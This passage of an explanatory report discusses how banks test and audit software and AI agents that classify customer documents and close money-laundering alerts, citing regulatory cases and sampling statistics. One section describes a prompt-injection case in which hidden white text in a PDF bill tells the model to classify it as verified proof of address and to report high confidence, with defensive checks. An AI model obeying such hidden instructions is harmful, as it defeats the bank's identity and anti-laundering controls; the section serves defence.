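| 80 to 90% | 1,000 | 86% | 170 of 200 | 85% | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 20,000 | | | | 308 | 710 |

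The software's stated confidence is about right in the lowest band and too high in the others. In the top band, reviewers found 2 per cent of labels wrong, with an interval of roughly 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, so chance doesn't explain the gap from the stated 0.3 per cent. That band also has the most wrong labels. If the bank raised its cut-off to 99 per cent, clerks would have to handle 4,000 more documents each month, and about 320 wrong labels would still get through.

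The bank should set the cut-off by measured accuracy and repeat the test for each important class and source, since overconfidence on trade documents can cancel out excessive caution on payslips in a combined result. It also has to compare the scores with fresh human judgements, not the old labels. Larson and Leach found that a model trained on systematically wrong labels learns the mistake and assigns high confidence to it, so checking against those labels would make the scores look sound.

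Some language models rate their own confidence in words. In *RICoT*, Khatri, Malagavalli and colleagues (2026) had a model in a system for dividing up finance files rate its confidence as high, moderate or low, and recorded these ratings as 9, 6 and 3. A bank can test each level in the same way to find out what share of the decisions are right, which for a 9 isn't necessarily 90 per cent.

### Unreadable scans and unfamiliar documents

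A classifier limited to a fixed list of labels assigns one even to a blank page. The tobacco archive contains placeholder pages saying that the image is not available online, most of them labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and each one classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with other labels.

Poor scans that people can still read also cause errors. When Han and colleagues removed the steps that straighten and clean up the image, their best system's extraction accuracy fell from 87 to 71 per cent. A bank should give the software an "unreadable" class that leads to a request for a better copy. Reviewers should sample that class too, because software that rejects legible documents may shut out customers with old phones.

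Reviewers should also be able to answer "none of these" when a document fits no existing class. About 5 per cent of the pages in the tobacco set fit none of its 16 classes. When the bank launches a product or a government redesigns its identity card, documents will arrive that are new to the software, and it may file them with high confidence under whatever they resemble. Someone should look at the "none of these" answers together each month, because ten similar ones probably mean that the bank needs another class.

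### Classes with unclear boundaries

Reviewers cannot say whether a label is wrong until the bank has defined the class. The tobacco set came without definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own and had a team check all 400,000 pages over about two years. They judged 10.5 per cent of the labels wrong. The rate was 1.5 per cent for résumés but 31 per cent for letters, and most of the letters they relabelled were memos.

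The best reported accuracy on that set is 98.8 per cent, which is possible only if the model reproduced most of the wrong labels. A bank that trains and tests software on its clerks' past decisions has the same problem.

Definitions have to cover documents that fit more than one category. Pictures of cheques appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and Larson and Leach assigned them to budgets, where they were more common. At a bank, an account statement may serve as both proof of address and proof of funds. If the bank neither allows two labels nor decides which takes precedence, reviewers will record disagreements about the rules as errors.

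### Files that contain several documents

Customers often send a passport, two payslips and a tax return as one file. If the software labels the whole file "passport", nobody can tell from the label that it also contains payslips. If it splits the file in the wrong place, the second page of a payslip may end up in the tax return.

Khatri and colleagues tested language models on 205 real files, containing 685 documents, from companies' invoicing and payments work. They counted a document as correct only if the model grouped exactly the right pages. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. In a separate test on the tobacco archive, they looked at 100 places where a small model had wrongly started a new document. Allowing for how often each error recurred, about a third of such errors came at a repeated header or a page marked as a continuation, such as "Page 2 of 2".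 The finance files were a selection that the researchers labelled themselves, without testing whether different people would draw the same boundaries.

Their method also assumes that each document's pages are next to each other. *Khondo* (2026), a benchmark built from Bangladeshi government forms, covers the harder case where pages are shuffled or interleaved, which can happen when someone drops a stack of paper before scanning it.

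The bank should sample whole files and check where each document begins and ends before judging the labels. It should calculate the error rate per document, because if it counts by file, a file with one correct label and three missed documents may pass.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A customer can also put text meant for the software in a document. A PDF of an electricity bill might include an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to classify the bill as verified proof of address. A language model receives the bank's instructions and the document's words together as text, and may follow either. Conventional classifiers don't follow instructions, but hidden keywords can still shift their scores.

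A reviewer who opens a bill containing hidden text sees nothing unusual on screen. The reviewer needs to compare an image of the page with the text the software received, which comes from the decision record. The bank can also automate this check for every document by running text recognition on the visible page, comparing the result with the text embedded in the file, and sending documents with large differences to a person.

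Random samples are unlikely to catch a handful of documents with hidden text meant to change their labels, and confidence scores won't help if that text also instructs the model to report high confidence. The bank can learn more by planting test documents with harmless hidden instructions and checking whether their labels change. It can also limit the damage by requiring more than a label to mark a customer as verified.

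### Tests on financial documents and what banks publish

The tests published in 2026 cover tasks close to document classification, and their results vary widely.

*FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 44 language models could sort 483 passages from American companies' annual reports into 11 kinds of accounting relationship. The best commercial model was right 92.8 per cent of the time, and the best model that a bank could run on its own computers was right 84.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy varied considerably between categories. The test used passages rather than whole documents, and the passages came from text that every model in an earlier test had picked out as relevant, which probably left out some of the hardest cases.

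Models review long documents less accurately than short ones. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models can find errors in financial documents. F1 scores were highest for industry research reports, which are short, at about 60 per cent. They fell to 29 per cent for legal documents and below 10 per cent for bond prospectuses. A bank that uses a second model to check its labels should test that model on the longest files it handles.

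*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that public rankings rely on curated, well-aligned scans. Its own main test of reading details from bank cheques used 3,748 synthetic images and no customer documents, so it cannot replace a test on a bank's own mail.

No bank appears to have published a sampling plan, an error limit or a measured recall for documents that software classifies on its own. The closest account is from OCBC, but it covers extraction rather than classification. Han and colleagues report that analysts there confirm or correct every extracted field before anyone uses it in a customer check, so the review is prior approval rather than an after-the-fact audit.

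## Correcting errors and feeding them back into the system

When reviewers confirm that the software wrongly closed a customer's case, the bank has to correct that case and find out whether the software has made the same mistake elsewhere. Correcting the case is urgent because a suspicious activity report (SAR) may be due. The wider search usually takes longer, and any software change it leads to needs its own test.

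### From a wrong closure to a reopened case

The restaurant owner's company received €48,000 from a seven-week-old firm and sent almost all of it abroad the next morning. Suppose the AI agent closed the alert on 3 March without addressing the transfer, a reviewer found the error in a random sample on 12 March, and a senior investigator confirmed it on 13 March.

The bank reopens the case that day. An investigator reviews the original transfer and all later activity on the account, then decides whether to file a SAR. A US bank would be wise to count its 30 days from 3 March, when the facts were already in its records. That gives the investigator until 2 April rather than 12 April.

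The bank should also correct the recorded outcome of the alert, because later decisions may depend on it. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built for the Norwegian bank DNB in which 18 of the inputs summarise how earlier alerts and cases on the sender and receiver ended. In a model like that, a wrong closure left uncorrected could make the account owner's next alert look safer than it is. Similarly, if software mislabelled a residence permit as a passport, the bank has to correct the label and withdraw the "identified" status that the wrong label triggered.

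Someone should search for similar closures on the same day. The search can start from the rule that raised the alert, the version of the agent and the other companies involved, since the seven-week-old firm may have paid more of the bank's customers. If a reviewer checks the 50 closures most like this one and finds 12 more wrong, that is enough reason to act.

The bank can then take away part of the agent's authority, such as its authority to close pass-through alerts. If the agent closes about 500 of these a week, sending them all to analysts would take about 167 hours at 20 minutes each, or the time of four full-time staff. Switching off the whole agent would take far more analyst time and do little extra good if the fault affects only pass-through alerts. The staff on duty should be able to impose such a limit immediately, but lifting it should require approval from someone more senior.

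In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe similar responses for conventional models. A model that no longer performs as expected may need adjustment, redevelopment, or an overlay, which is a correction applied on top of its output. The guidance does not cover agents, but a rule that sends every pass-through alert to a person works much like an overlay.

### Finding the cause

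In this example, the decision log shows that all 13 wrong closures were made after 9 February, when the bank shortened the agent's prompt to save processing time. The change removed the instruction to explain the payments that raised the alert.

The timing suggests that the prompt caused the error, and the bank can test this directly. It runs the stored alert 20 times with the current prompt and 20 times with the missing instruction restored, and changes nothing else. It repeats the runs because an agent may give different answers to the same alert. If the agent escalates the alert twice with the current prompt and 19 times with the restored instruction, the prompt is very probably the cause. This result would be much stronger evidence than the agent's own explanation.

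The same method works for other suspected causes, although each calls for a different correction.

| Where the fault lies | Typical sign | Correction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rule | The software applied the rule correctly, but the rule is too lenient | Change the rule | The change affects customers for whom the old rule worked |
| Threshold | Wrong closures scored just below the cut-off | Lower the cut-off, so the software closes fewer alerts | Analysts get more alerts, and confident mistakes remain |
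| Prompt | Errors begin with a new version and omit the same question | Restore or add an instruction | Decisions on unrelated alerts change too |
| Retrieved guidance | The agent followed an outdated policy | Replace the policy and remove the old copy from the search index | Another copy remains in a different folder |
| Training data | The model is confidently wrong about cases that analysts used to close too readily | Correct the labels and retrain | Too few corrected examples to change what the model learned |
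| Data feed | Names or payments are missing from the record | Repair the feed and run the affected alerts again | The bank repairs new records but not old ones |

An error can have more than one cause. The agent ignored the €48,000 because its prompt had been shortened, but someone had also approved that prompt without testing it on pass-through alerts. If the bank restores the instruction but doesn't change how it tests prompts, the next edit may cause a similar fault.

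### Running a look-back

A look-back is a new review of past decisions after a fault is found. The OCC ordered one at Community Federal Savings Bank in April 2026, but a bank that finds a fault itself should start one without waiting for an order.

The review period should start when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. The log dates the fault here to 9 February. To check this, reviewers can take a random sample of 314 pass-through closures from the two weeks before that date. If no more than two are wrong, the bank can rule out an error rate of 2 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. If more are wrong, the fault may be older than the prompt, and the bank tests an earlier fortnight. The same search works when the logs give no start date. A period with a normal error rate of 0.5 per cent would fail this test about 21 per cent of the time, so a single failure justifies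 a closer look before the bank extends the review by months.

The affected group is all 2,400 pass-through alerts that the agent closed between 9 February and 13 March, including those on customers who have since left. The bank should also sample closed alerts from other rules, because the shortened prompt applied to them too.

Next, the bank runs the 2,400 alerts through the corrected agent, using the records as they stood at the time. Suppose it escalates 300 and closes 2,100. People review all 300 escalated alerts and find that 100 were wrongly closed the first time. They also review a random 300 of the 2,100, because the corrected agent may share some of the old one's blind spots. If none of those 300 was wrongly closed, the bank can rule out 20 or more wrong closures among the 2,100. The 600 reviews take 200 hours, compared with 800 for all 2,400 alerts.

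*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a similar design for job advertisements labelled by an AI. A person reads every advertisement that the AI flagged or found ambiguous, every one whose AI label conflicts with another data field, and a random sample of the rest. The design then uses the share of AI labels that the person overturns in the sample to correct the totals for the advertisements nobody read. The paper also warns about small pilots. In one test, a pilot of 400 records contained only four misses, too few for the paper's diagnostic to be conclusive.

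Correcting the totals is enough for a researcher, but a bank must report individual suspicions. If reviewers had found three wrong closures among the 300 sampled alerts, there would probably be about 21 among all 2,100, and the sample would have identified only three of them. The bank could look for a feature the three share and review every alert with that feature. If it found no shared feature, it would have to review the remaining 1,800 alerts, which would take another 600 hours. Sampling is therefore best for finding how far the problem extends and for ruling out groups that appear unaffected. The bank should review every alert in a group known to contain many wrong closures.

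The bank should write down its stopping rule before it starts. A reasonable rule is to stop when every neighbouring period and type of alert has passed its sample test and an investigator has decided every case that reviewers reopened. A bank short of investigators should hire help or take the most serious cases first, but the shortage does not make the remaining cases less suspicious.

### Testing and approving the fix

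The 100 wrong closures from the look-back are a poor test for the corrected agent. The bank found them by reviewing alerts that the corrected agent had escalated, so the agent would score 100 out of 100.

A fair test of a new version of the agent uses alerts that people selected without its help. It needs wrong closures from earlier random reviews, to see whether the new version catches them. It also needs alerts that the old version rightly escalated, because a new prompt can break something that used to work, and a test of past misses alone would not show this. It needs correct closures as well, to measure the extra work. If the agent closes 18,000 alerts a week and the new version would escalate 4 per cent of those that the old one rightly closed, analysts would get about 720 more alerts a week. At 20 minutes each, that is 240 hours, or six full-time staff.

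These alerts must not be used for tuning. If an engineer pastes the restaurant owner's case into the prompt as an example, the agent's success on that case no longer shows that it can handle others. The Dutch Banking Association recommends keeping a test set unseen until the end and putting all of a customer's records in the same part of the data. If a customer's records appear in both the training and test data, a model can do well on the test by recognising that customer.

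The bank should record the error, its cause, the exact change, the test results, who approved the change and when it took effect. The engineer who wrote the change should not approve it. SR 26-2 notes that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The record also helps the next investigator, who may need to know why a sentence is in the prompt before deleting it.

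Once the new version is live, people should review all its pass-through closures for a while before they return to sampling.

### Telling chance from a change in the error rate

Some faults first appear as an increase in the number of errors. Suppose the bank reviews 1,000 closures at random every week and normally finds that 0.5 per cent are wrong. It expects five errors a week, but it will often find three or eight by chance. A control chart plots the weekly count against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. A common choice is three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the normal count:

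np + 3 × √(np(1 − p)) = 5 + 3 × √4.975 = 11.7

Here n is the number of reviews and p is the normal error rate. Twelve or more errors therefore raise an alarm. If the error rate has not changed, a false alarm occurs about once every three and a half years.

The rule is slow to detect moderate changes. If the error rate doubles to 1 per cent, the bank expects to find ten errors a week, and the chance of finding 12 or more is only about 30 per cent. An alarm therefore takes 3.3 weeks on average, and there is a 6 per cent chance of none within eight weeks. With 18,000 closures a week, the doubling adds 90 wrong closures a week, or about 300 before the average alarm. The delay between a closure and its review lengthens the wait further. A bank that reviews only 250 closures a week would set its limit at five errors and wait about nine weeks for an alarm.

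A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, reacts sooner because it adds up moderate excesses from successive weeks:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 7)

In this formula, xₜ is the number of errors in week t, and 7 is a reference value between the normal five and the ten that the bank wants to detect. The total never falls below zero, so a good month does not cancel out a later bad one. The bank raises an alarm when the total reaches 6, which gives about as many false alarms as the three-sigma rule. If reviewers find 9, 10 and 8 errors in successive weeks, starting from zero, the total rises to 2, 5 and then 6, and the alarm comes in the third week, even though no single week reached the 12 errors needed to trigger the three-sigma rule.

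| True error rate | Average wait with the three-sigma rule | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no change) | About 3.5 years to a false alarm | About 3.5 years to a false alarm |
| 0.75% | 13 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 3.3 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 2% | 1 week | 1 week |

The cumulative sum helps most with small, lasting increases. For a sudden large one, the two methods are equally fast.

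Neither would have helped much in the restaurant case. A weekly sample of 1,000 includes only about 28 pass-through closures, of which about 4 per cent are wrong, so the expected number of errors rises only from five to about six. At that rate, the three-sigma rule would take almost a year on average to raise an alarm. A reviewer who notices that two wrong closures skip the same question can find the fault much sooner. The bank therefore has to look for the cause of each error, even when the weekly total is normal. If the cause could affect other alerts, the error is not isolated, whatever the chart shows. Separate charts for important alert types also help, although they need more reviews and produce more false alarms in total.

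A change in reviewers can also trigger an alarm. If a stricter reviewer joins the team, the number of findings may jump even though the agent performs as before. Planted cases with known answers can help show whether the reviewers or the agent changed. The chart must also exclude cases that reviewers picked because they looked suspicious.

### Signals that can arrive sooner

Software can monitor the agent's inputs and decisions every day without waiting for human review. One obvious measure is the share of alerts the agent closes. Suppose it normally closes 80 per cent of 22,500 weekly alerts. Chance alone would give that share a standard deviation of about 0.27 percentage points, so a rise to 82 per cent would stand out within the week. But if the number of wrong closures doubled from 90 to 180 and nothing else changed, the closure rate would rise only to 80.4 per cent, which could easily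 be chance. A stable closure rate therefore does not show that the error rate is stable.

The bank can also check whether the incoming data have changed. The Dutch Banking Association describes the population stability index (PSI), which divides a variable into bands and compares the current share in each band, a, with the earlier share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

If small, medium and large payments made up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of alerts last year and make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent now, the index is about 0.06, compared with zero if nothing had changed. A missing data field can push the index up within hours, whereas the resulting wrong closures might take weeks to show up in reviews. Christmas shopping may also raise the index. The association advises banks to treat a breach as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

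A bank can check for version changes in the agent's underlying model by running the same 500 stored alerts through the agent every night and counting how many decisions differ from the night before. Some will differ by chance, so the bank first needs to know how many usually do. If that number doubles on a night when the bank changed nothing, a vendor may have altered the model. This check can give a warning before the altered model has closed many live alerts, but it cannot show whether the new decisions are better or worse.

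Like other live supervision, these daily checks miss a fault that was present from the start, so the bank still needs the slower random reviews.

### The feedback loop and its labels

Besides correcting known faults, banks use the results of everyday work to keep their models up to date. The Dutch Banking Association describes a feedback loop for transaction monitoring that involves data scientists, analysts, compliance staff, subject experts and senior management. Analysts receive each alert with an explanation of why the model raised it. They record whether the behaviour was risky and can report that the explanation was unclear. Experienced colleagues check a sample of these assessments before the bank relies on them. Complaints, incident reports, supervisors' findings and publications from the Financial Intelligence Unit also feed into the loop.

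The analysts' answers become labels that a model learns to predict. The association distinguishes a periodic refresh, in which the bank retrains the model on recent data at set times, from retraining after performance drops. If retraining does not help, the bank has to redevelop the model, for example by adding new data sources. The association believes that fully automating the refresh is rarely practical, because labels arrive late and automatic retraining cannot guarantee that the model still covers every kind of laundering.

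A filed SAR is an imperfect label for a case that the model should not have closed, because it records the bank's suspicion, and the bank rarely learns whether the customer was guilty, as Jullum and colleagues point out. They argue that suspicion is still the right thing to predict, because the bank's legal task is to report suspicions, not to prove crimes. Even so, the label depends on the analyst, since a cautious one may file a SAR on a payment that a colleague would have closed.

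The absence of a SAR is even harder to interpret. An investigator may have found an innocent explanation, the investigation may still be open, or nobody may have looked. Triage is also meant to identify alerts that deserve investigation, and such an alert can still turn out to be innocent once the customer produces an invoice. If the bank labels that alert "no SAR, so safe to close", the model learns to close similar alerts before anyone asks for the invoice.

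The Dutch Banking Association lists internal escalations and the decision to end a customer relationship as alternative labels, and concludes that there is no gold standard. A bank can at least record more than a yes or no, with separate entries for whether the alert deserved investigation, whether a SAR followed, how thorough the investigation was and who made the decision. The restaurant owner's alert would then count as a wrong closure even if the investigator found a good explanation and filed no SAR.

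### What a system cannot learn from its own closures

The feedback loop is incomplete because the analysts who supply the labels never see the cases the agent closes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes selective labels as a situation where an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. The same problem has long existed in medicine, where it is called verification bias. If only patients with a positive first test get the definitive test, doctors do not learn how many sick patients the first test missed.

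The triage model in the earlier example closes alerts on small import firms too readily, and no label shows that those closures were wrong. When the bank retrains the model on the alerts that analysts investigated, the training data includes few or no small import firms, so the new version may keep the old mistake. Adding the automatic closures to the training data as innocent cases makes this worse, because the model's errors are then used as correct labels.

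Missed payment fraud is easier to discover than missed money laundering. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), it eventually becomes clear whether a payment was fraudulent if the fraud system lets it through, but not if the system blocks it. Cardholders usually complain when their money is gone, but a launderer whose alert the bank has closed has good reason to keep quiet, so methods that work for card fraud may not work for money laundering.

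*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) shows that when only some cases have labels, a model's average error over the whole population cannot be calculated without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the choice of cases to label depended only on recorded information. This assumption fails if, for example, an analyst escalated an alert because of an unrecorded remark on the telephone.

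De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here even when all the relevant information is on record, because weighting cannot restore a type of case that nobody ever labelled. They propose adding labels for cases on which experts decide consistently. In a bank, that could save work on alerts where the consensus is sound. But if analysts had consistently closed alerts on small import firms too readily, the method would repeat their mistake.

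### Random reviews, weighting and a separate test set

Random reviews of closed alerts provide training examples that the model's own decisions would otherwise have excluded. When the bank adds these examples to the training data, it has to account for how it selected them. In the earlier example, analysts investigated all 20,000 escalated alerts in a month, but reviewers checked only 1,400 of the 80,000 closures. Without weights, closures would make up less than 7 per cent of the training data, although they are 80 per cent of the alerts. To correct this, the bank can count each reviewed closure as 10, 40 or 100 cases, depending on its stratum.

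The single wrong closure in the largest stratum would have a weight of 100, so the model might learn irrelevant details of that one customer. Pooling several months of reviews reduces this risk. Wrong closures that reviewers found by following a hunch can also serve as training examples, but they do not belong in a test set meant to measure the error rate.

Random selection of cases for review can give some cases a higher chance than others. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied how insurers choose claims to investigate. Insurers commonly choose the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. The paper proposes selecting claims at random instead, with each claim's chance proportional to that probability. A claim with a score of 2 per cent is then twice as likely to be investigated as one with 1 per cent, but both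 have some chance. In simulations, always choosing the highest scores could leave the model with wrong estimates however long it ran, while random selection appeared to lead to the right ones.

An insurer can provably update its model as if it had chosen claims completely at random, provided the selection depends only on what the insurer has already observed. The proof assumes that the model has the right mathematical form. A bank cannot be sure of that, so it should still log each alert's chance of selection.

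Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) report less encouraging results from real card payments in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*. They used 12 million transactions over 60 days, with a limit of 100 investigations a day. Replacing five of the 100 riskiest transactions with random ones made detection significantly worse. This is unsurprising because only about 0.2 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day would find less than one fraud on average over the 60 days. A bank that reviews 1,000 closures a week with an error rate of 0.5 per cent has more to learn from, because it finds about five errors every week.

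Carcillo and colleagues got better results by adding 1,000 random transactions a day to the training data and labelling them genuine without investigation. This raised precision among the 100 highest-risk alerts by 5.84 per cent. The method works because nearly all random payments are genuine. A bank that did the same with automatic closures would also be right most of the time, but the few it got wrong would be the mistakes it wants the model to stop making. The experiment also measured how much fraud the system caught over two months, not whether it began to catch a kind of fraud it had been missing.

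The closest evidence on money laundering comes from the DNB model. Jullum and colleagues trained it on reported transactions, alerts the bank had investigated but not reported, and ordinary transactions that had raised no alert. They compared versions by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random reported transaction above a random unreported one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

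| Training data | AUC on all transactions | AUC on alerts only |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.907 | 0.822 |
| Without unreported alerts | 0.852 | 0.706 |
| Without ordinary transactions | 0.872 | 0.819 |

All three versions were trained on the same number of transactions, so the differences come from the mix of transactions. The model trained only on alerts ranked other alerts about as well as the full model, but it did worse when the test also included ordinary transactions. A triage model trained only on escalated alerts may have the same difficulty with the alerts it closes. Because the test treated every unreported transaction as legitimate, it could not reveal crimes that DNB had missed.

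A bank also needs a set of random reviews that it never uses for training. The US tax authority has long kept two sets of audits separate. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), it trains the model that selects tax returns for audit on a research sample of about 13,000 to 15,000 returns a year. The audits that the model selects are never used to retrain it or to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. Weights also matter, since the average adjustment in the 2010 research sample was $2,177 per return without them and $1,034 with them.

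The tax authority uses the research sample both to train the model and to estimate unpaid tax. A bank that wants an unbiased test of a new model should go further and split its random reviews by customer into training and test sets before anyone starts tuning. It also has to replace the test cases from time to time, because engineers learn a little about them each time they see the results and adjust the model. After enough rounds, a good score may show only that they have fitted the model to those cases.

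## Testing whether the review works

When reviewers find few errors, either the software is accurate or the review is missing the software's mistakes. An internal auditor or examiner has to find out which, without relying on the review team's conclusions. The table lists the tests in the order to run them. Tests of the records come first because even a random sample is of little use if it is drawn from an incomplete list.

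| Question | What the auditor does | Reason to fail the review |
|---|---|---|
| Do the decision records match the source systems? | Traces payments from the ledger to the decisions, and decisions back to the ledger | Payments or alerts are missing and nobody can explain why |
| Does a second draw give the same sample? | Runs the selection again from the stored list | The cases differ, or the bank did not keep the list |
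| Are the reviewers independent? | Finds out who sets their targets and who can overrule them | The people who run the software can change a finding |
| Do planted errors come to light? | Plants wrong closures in the review queue and test customers at the start of the process | Reviewers approve the closures, or the test customers raise no alert |
| Do findings lead to changes? | Follows old findings to the reopened case and the corrected software | The same error returns, or a finding has vanished |
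| Does the board see the error rate and its uncertainty? | Compares the board's papers with the reviewers' raw results | The board sees only a pass rate |

Regulators' cases against banks and brokerages show what these tests can and can't catch. Only the Community Federal Savings Bank case concerns alerts that software closed by itself. The faults in the other cases arose in ordinary monitoring software and manual reports, but an AI that closes alerts depends on the same kinds of data and the same managers.

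### The order against Community Federal Savings Bank

Community Federal, a savings bank in Woodhaven, New York, had greatly expanded its payment processing since 2020 and used an automated system to triage its alerts. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2026), deficiencies in the system's logic, data and methodology led it to close "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including alerts that should have gone to a person. Both sides signed the order on 24 April 2026, and the OCC published it on 21 May. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

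The order does not describe the system as AI, name a supplier or give the percentage. It also does not state whether anyone sampled the closed alerts, so it does not confirm Berkovic's explanation that nobody did.

The OCC also criticised the bank's independent testing because the internal auditor had missed weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering programme and had not properly included or tested its high-risk areas. To avoid this, an auditor can list everything the software decides, with current volumes and the date of the last test. The list should make it easy to spot a payments business that has doubled since its last test.

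Matching records might have exposed the faulty data, but probably not the faulty logic, because a wrong closure can have a complete record. To find the faulty logic, the auditor could have asked an experienced investigator to rework a random sample of closed alerts. If 5 per cent of the closures were wrong, a random sample of 59 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

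The OCC had to clear the outside consultant, method, scope and timetable before the look-back it ordered could start. The consultant's report must list every case in which the bank rejected a recommendation to file or correct a SAR, with the bank's reasons. An auditor can ask any review team for a similar list to see which findings managers overruled.

### Matching decisions to the source systems

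The auditor should start from the bank's payment ledger, because the monitoring system's own list cannot show what never reached it.

In June 2016, Metro Bank in Britain launched a monitoring system that accepted a payment only if the system already held the account's record. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the software that gathered the data looked for the wrong date and left the account record out. The monitoring system then rejected every payment on that account until the record next changed. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank, which imposed a fine of £16.7 million, reports that this lasted about three years and affected some 166,000 accounts. This and other faults left more than 60 million transactions unmonitored, about 6 per cent of the bank's total, with a combined value of over £51 billion.

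An auditor could have found this fault in a day or two by sampling payments from the ledger. If 6 per cent of payments were unmonitored, a random sample of 60 would have about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing closed alerts could not have exposed the fault, because the rejected payments never raised alerts.

Banks can also compare record counts every day, but they need to check the number of rejected records as well as whether the totals agree. From December 2020, Metro compared the number of records sent to the monitoring system with the number the system accepted plus the number it rejected. The FCA considers that effective checks of this kind could have exposed the fault sooner. But the payment totals would have balanced during the fault, because the system received the payments and rejected them, so Metro would have had to notice the number of rejections.

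Metro put rejected records in folders called "Bad Data", and staff checked them only intermittently. The feed also contained internal transfers that did not need monitoring, so until December 2020 the bank could not tell how many customer payments the system was rejecting. An auditor should therefore ask why each group of records was rejected, even when the totals agree.

The check should cover the value of transactions as well as their number. When UBS Financial Services introduced a new monitoring system in early 2021, some of its data on foreign-currency wires came from a 4 p.m. feed instead of the complete end-of-day file. Staff also changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which stopped wires with the new label from reaching the system. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 3 August,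 reports that over more than two years UBS failed to monitor, or to monitor adequately, 4 per cent of these wires by number but 20 per cent by value.

An auditor who picked wires completely at random would need 74 for a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one. If each wire's chance of selection were proportional to its value, 14 would be enough. The auditor would also have to compare details such as the sender and recipient, because some wires reached the system without those details.

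UBS's other checks missed the gap. FinCEN found that monthly reports on the new model's performance showed no problems, because no group was responsible for tracing the wire data back to its source. The system also had no exception queue (a list of records it could not process), so there were no rejections to inspect.

Before the new system, UBS relied on a spreadsheet report that staff assembled by copying data from four systems. It flagged households whose foreign-currency wires exceeded $300,000 in a month. For about two years, an error caused the report to understate the value of the wires, and hundreds of transactions raised no alert. Recalculating some households' totals from the original records probably would have exposed the error, but counting the wires would not have. In 2020, internal auditors wrongly concluded that UBS's stopgap controls were adequate. UBS admitted these facts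 in its settlement with FinCEN.

### Drawing the sample again

To repeat a draw, the auditor needs the list as it stood at the time, the selection program, and the seed. The seed is a starting number that makes the program produce the same "random" numbers each time. The second draw should select the same cases. If the bank used a spreadsheet, it needs to have saved the random numbers as fixed values, because many spreadsheets generate new ones whenever someone edits the file.

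The auditor should also check when and how the bank chose the seed. A manager who can try several seeds can pick the sample with the fewest difficult cases. One safeguard is to freeze the list first and then take the seed from something nobody at the bank controls, such as the next national lottery numbers.

Next, the auditor compares the cases drawn with the cases reviewed. If the bank drew and reviewed 1,400 cases, but 35 of those reviewed were not among those drawn, someone replaced 35 of the original cases. The auditor can then recalculate the error rate from the reviewers' original answers, counting unresolved cases as the bank's rules require.

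If the bank didn't keep the list or the seed, the auditor can at least check whether the sample resembles the closures it came from. Suppose 30 per cent of the closures in a stratum involve more than 20 payments. A random sample of 600 closures from that stratum should include about 180 of them. If it includes only 120, chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall, and reviewers may have been avoiding the long cases.

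A bank could pass this test even if it had the same fault as Metro, UBS or Starling, because it can draw a random sample from a list that leaves out everything that raised no alert.

### Checking the reviewers' independence

Reviewers in a separate department may still depend on the people whose software they check. The auditor should ask who sets their bonuses and deadlines, who can reassign them, and who can change a finding. If reviewers first called 30 closures wrong but the final count is 17, the auditor should also read the 13 findings that changed. A senior investigator may have found a document that explains each payment. But if the manager of the AI project reclassified the 13 closures as "poor record", the reviewers were not independent in practice.

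Review records can also be false. The brokerage Canaccord Genuity relied on automatically generated reports to detect suspicious trading, but its staff often left them unreviewed for months or years. When the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, began to focus on these reviews, two compliance employees falsified records to make it look as if they were doing the work. Canaccord admitted this in its settlement with FinCEN and dismissed both employees. Preliminary look-back results show that it failed to file at least 160 SARs. The case was announced on 6 March 2026 with a penalty of $80 million, according to *FinCEN, the SEC and FINRA Assess an $80 Million Penalty*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

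An auditor would have had to compare Canaccord's review forms with the system's access logs, because someone who never opened a report can't have reviewed it. An auditor who only checked that every report had a completed form could have passed the firm, and redrawing a sample would not have helped.

Reworking cases can show that reviews were poor even when the records are genuine. In 2016, FINRA examined more than 50 sampled transactions at Canaccord and concluded from the retained records that the investigation of flagged securities "did not appear to be adequate".

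### Planting errors at the start of the process

An auditor can plant wrongly closed cases in the review queue to measure how well reviewers recognise errors. The auditor can also plant a test customer at the start of the process to check every step before a case reaches the reviewers.

Such a test would have been valuable at Starling. From July 2017 to January 2023, its software compared individual customers only with sanctioned people who had British citizenship or residence. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, these were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK's list. An auditor who created one test customer with a name picked at random from the full list would have had about a 99 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

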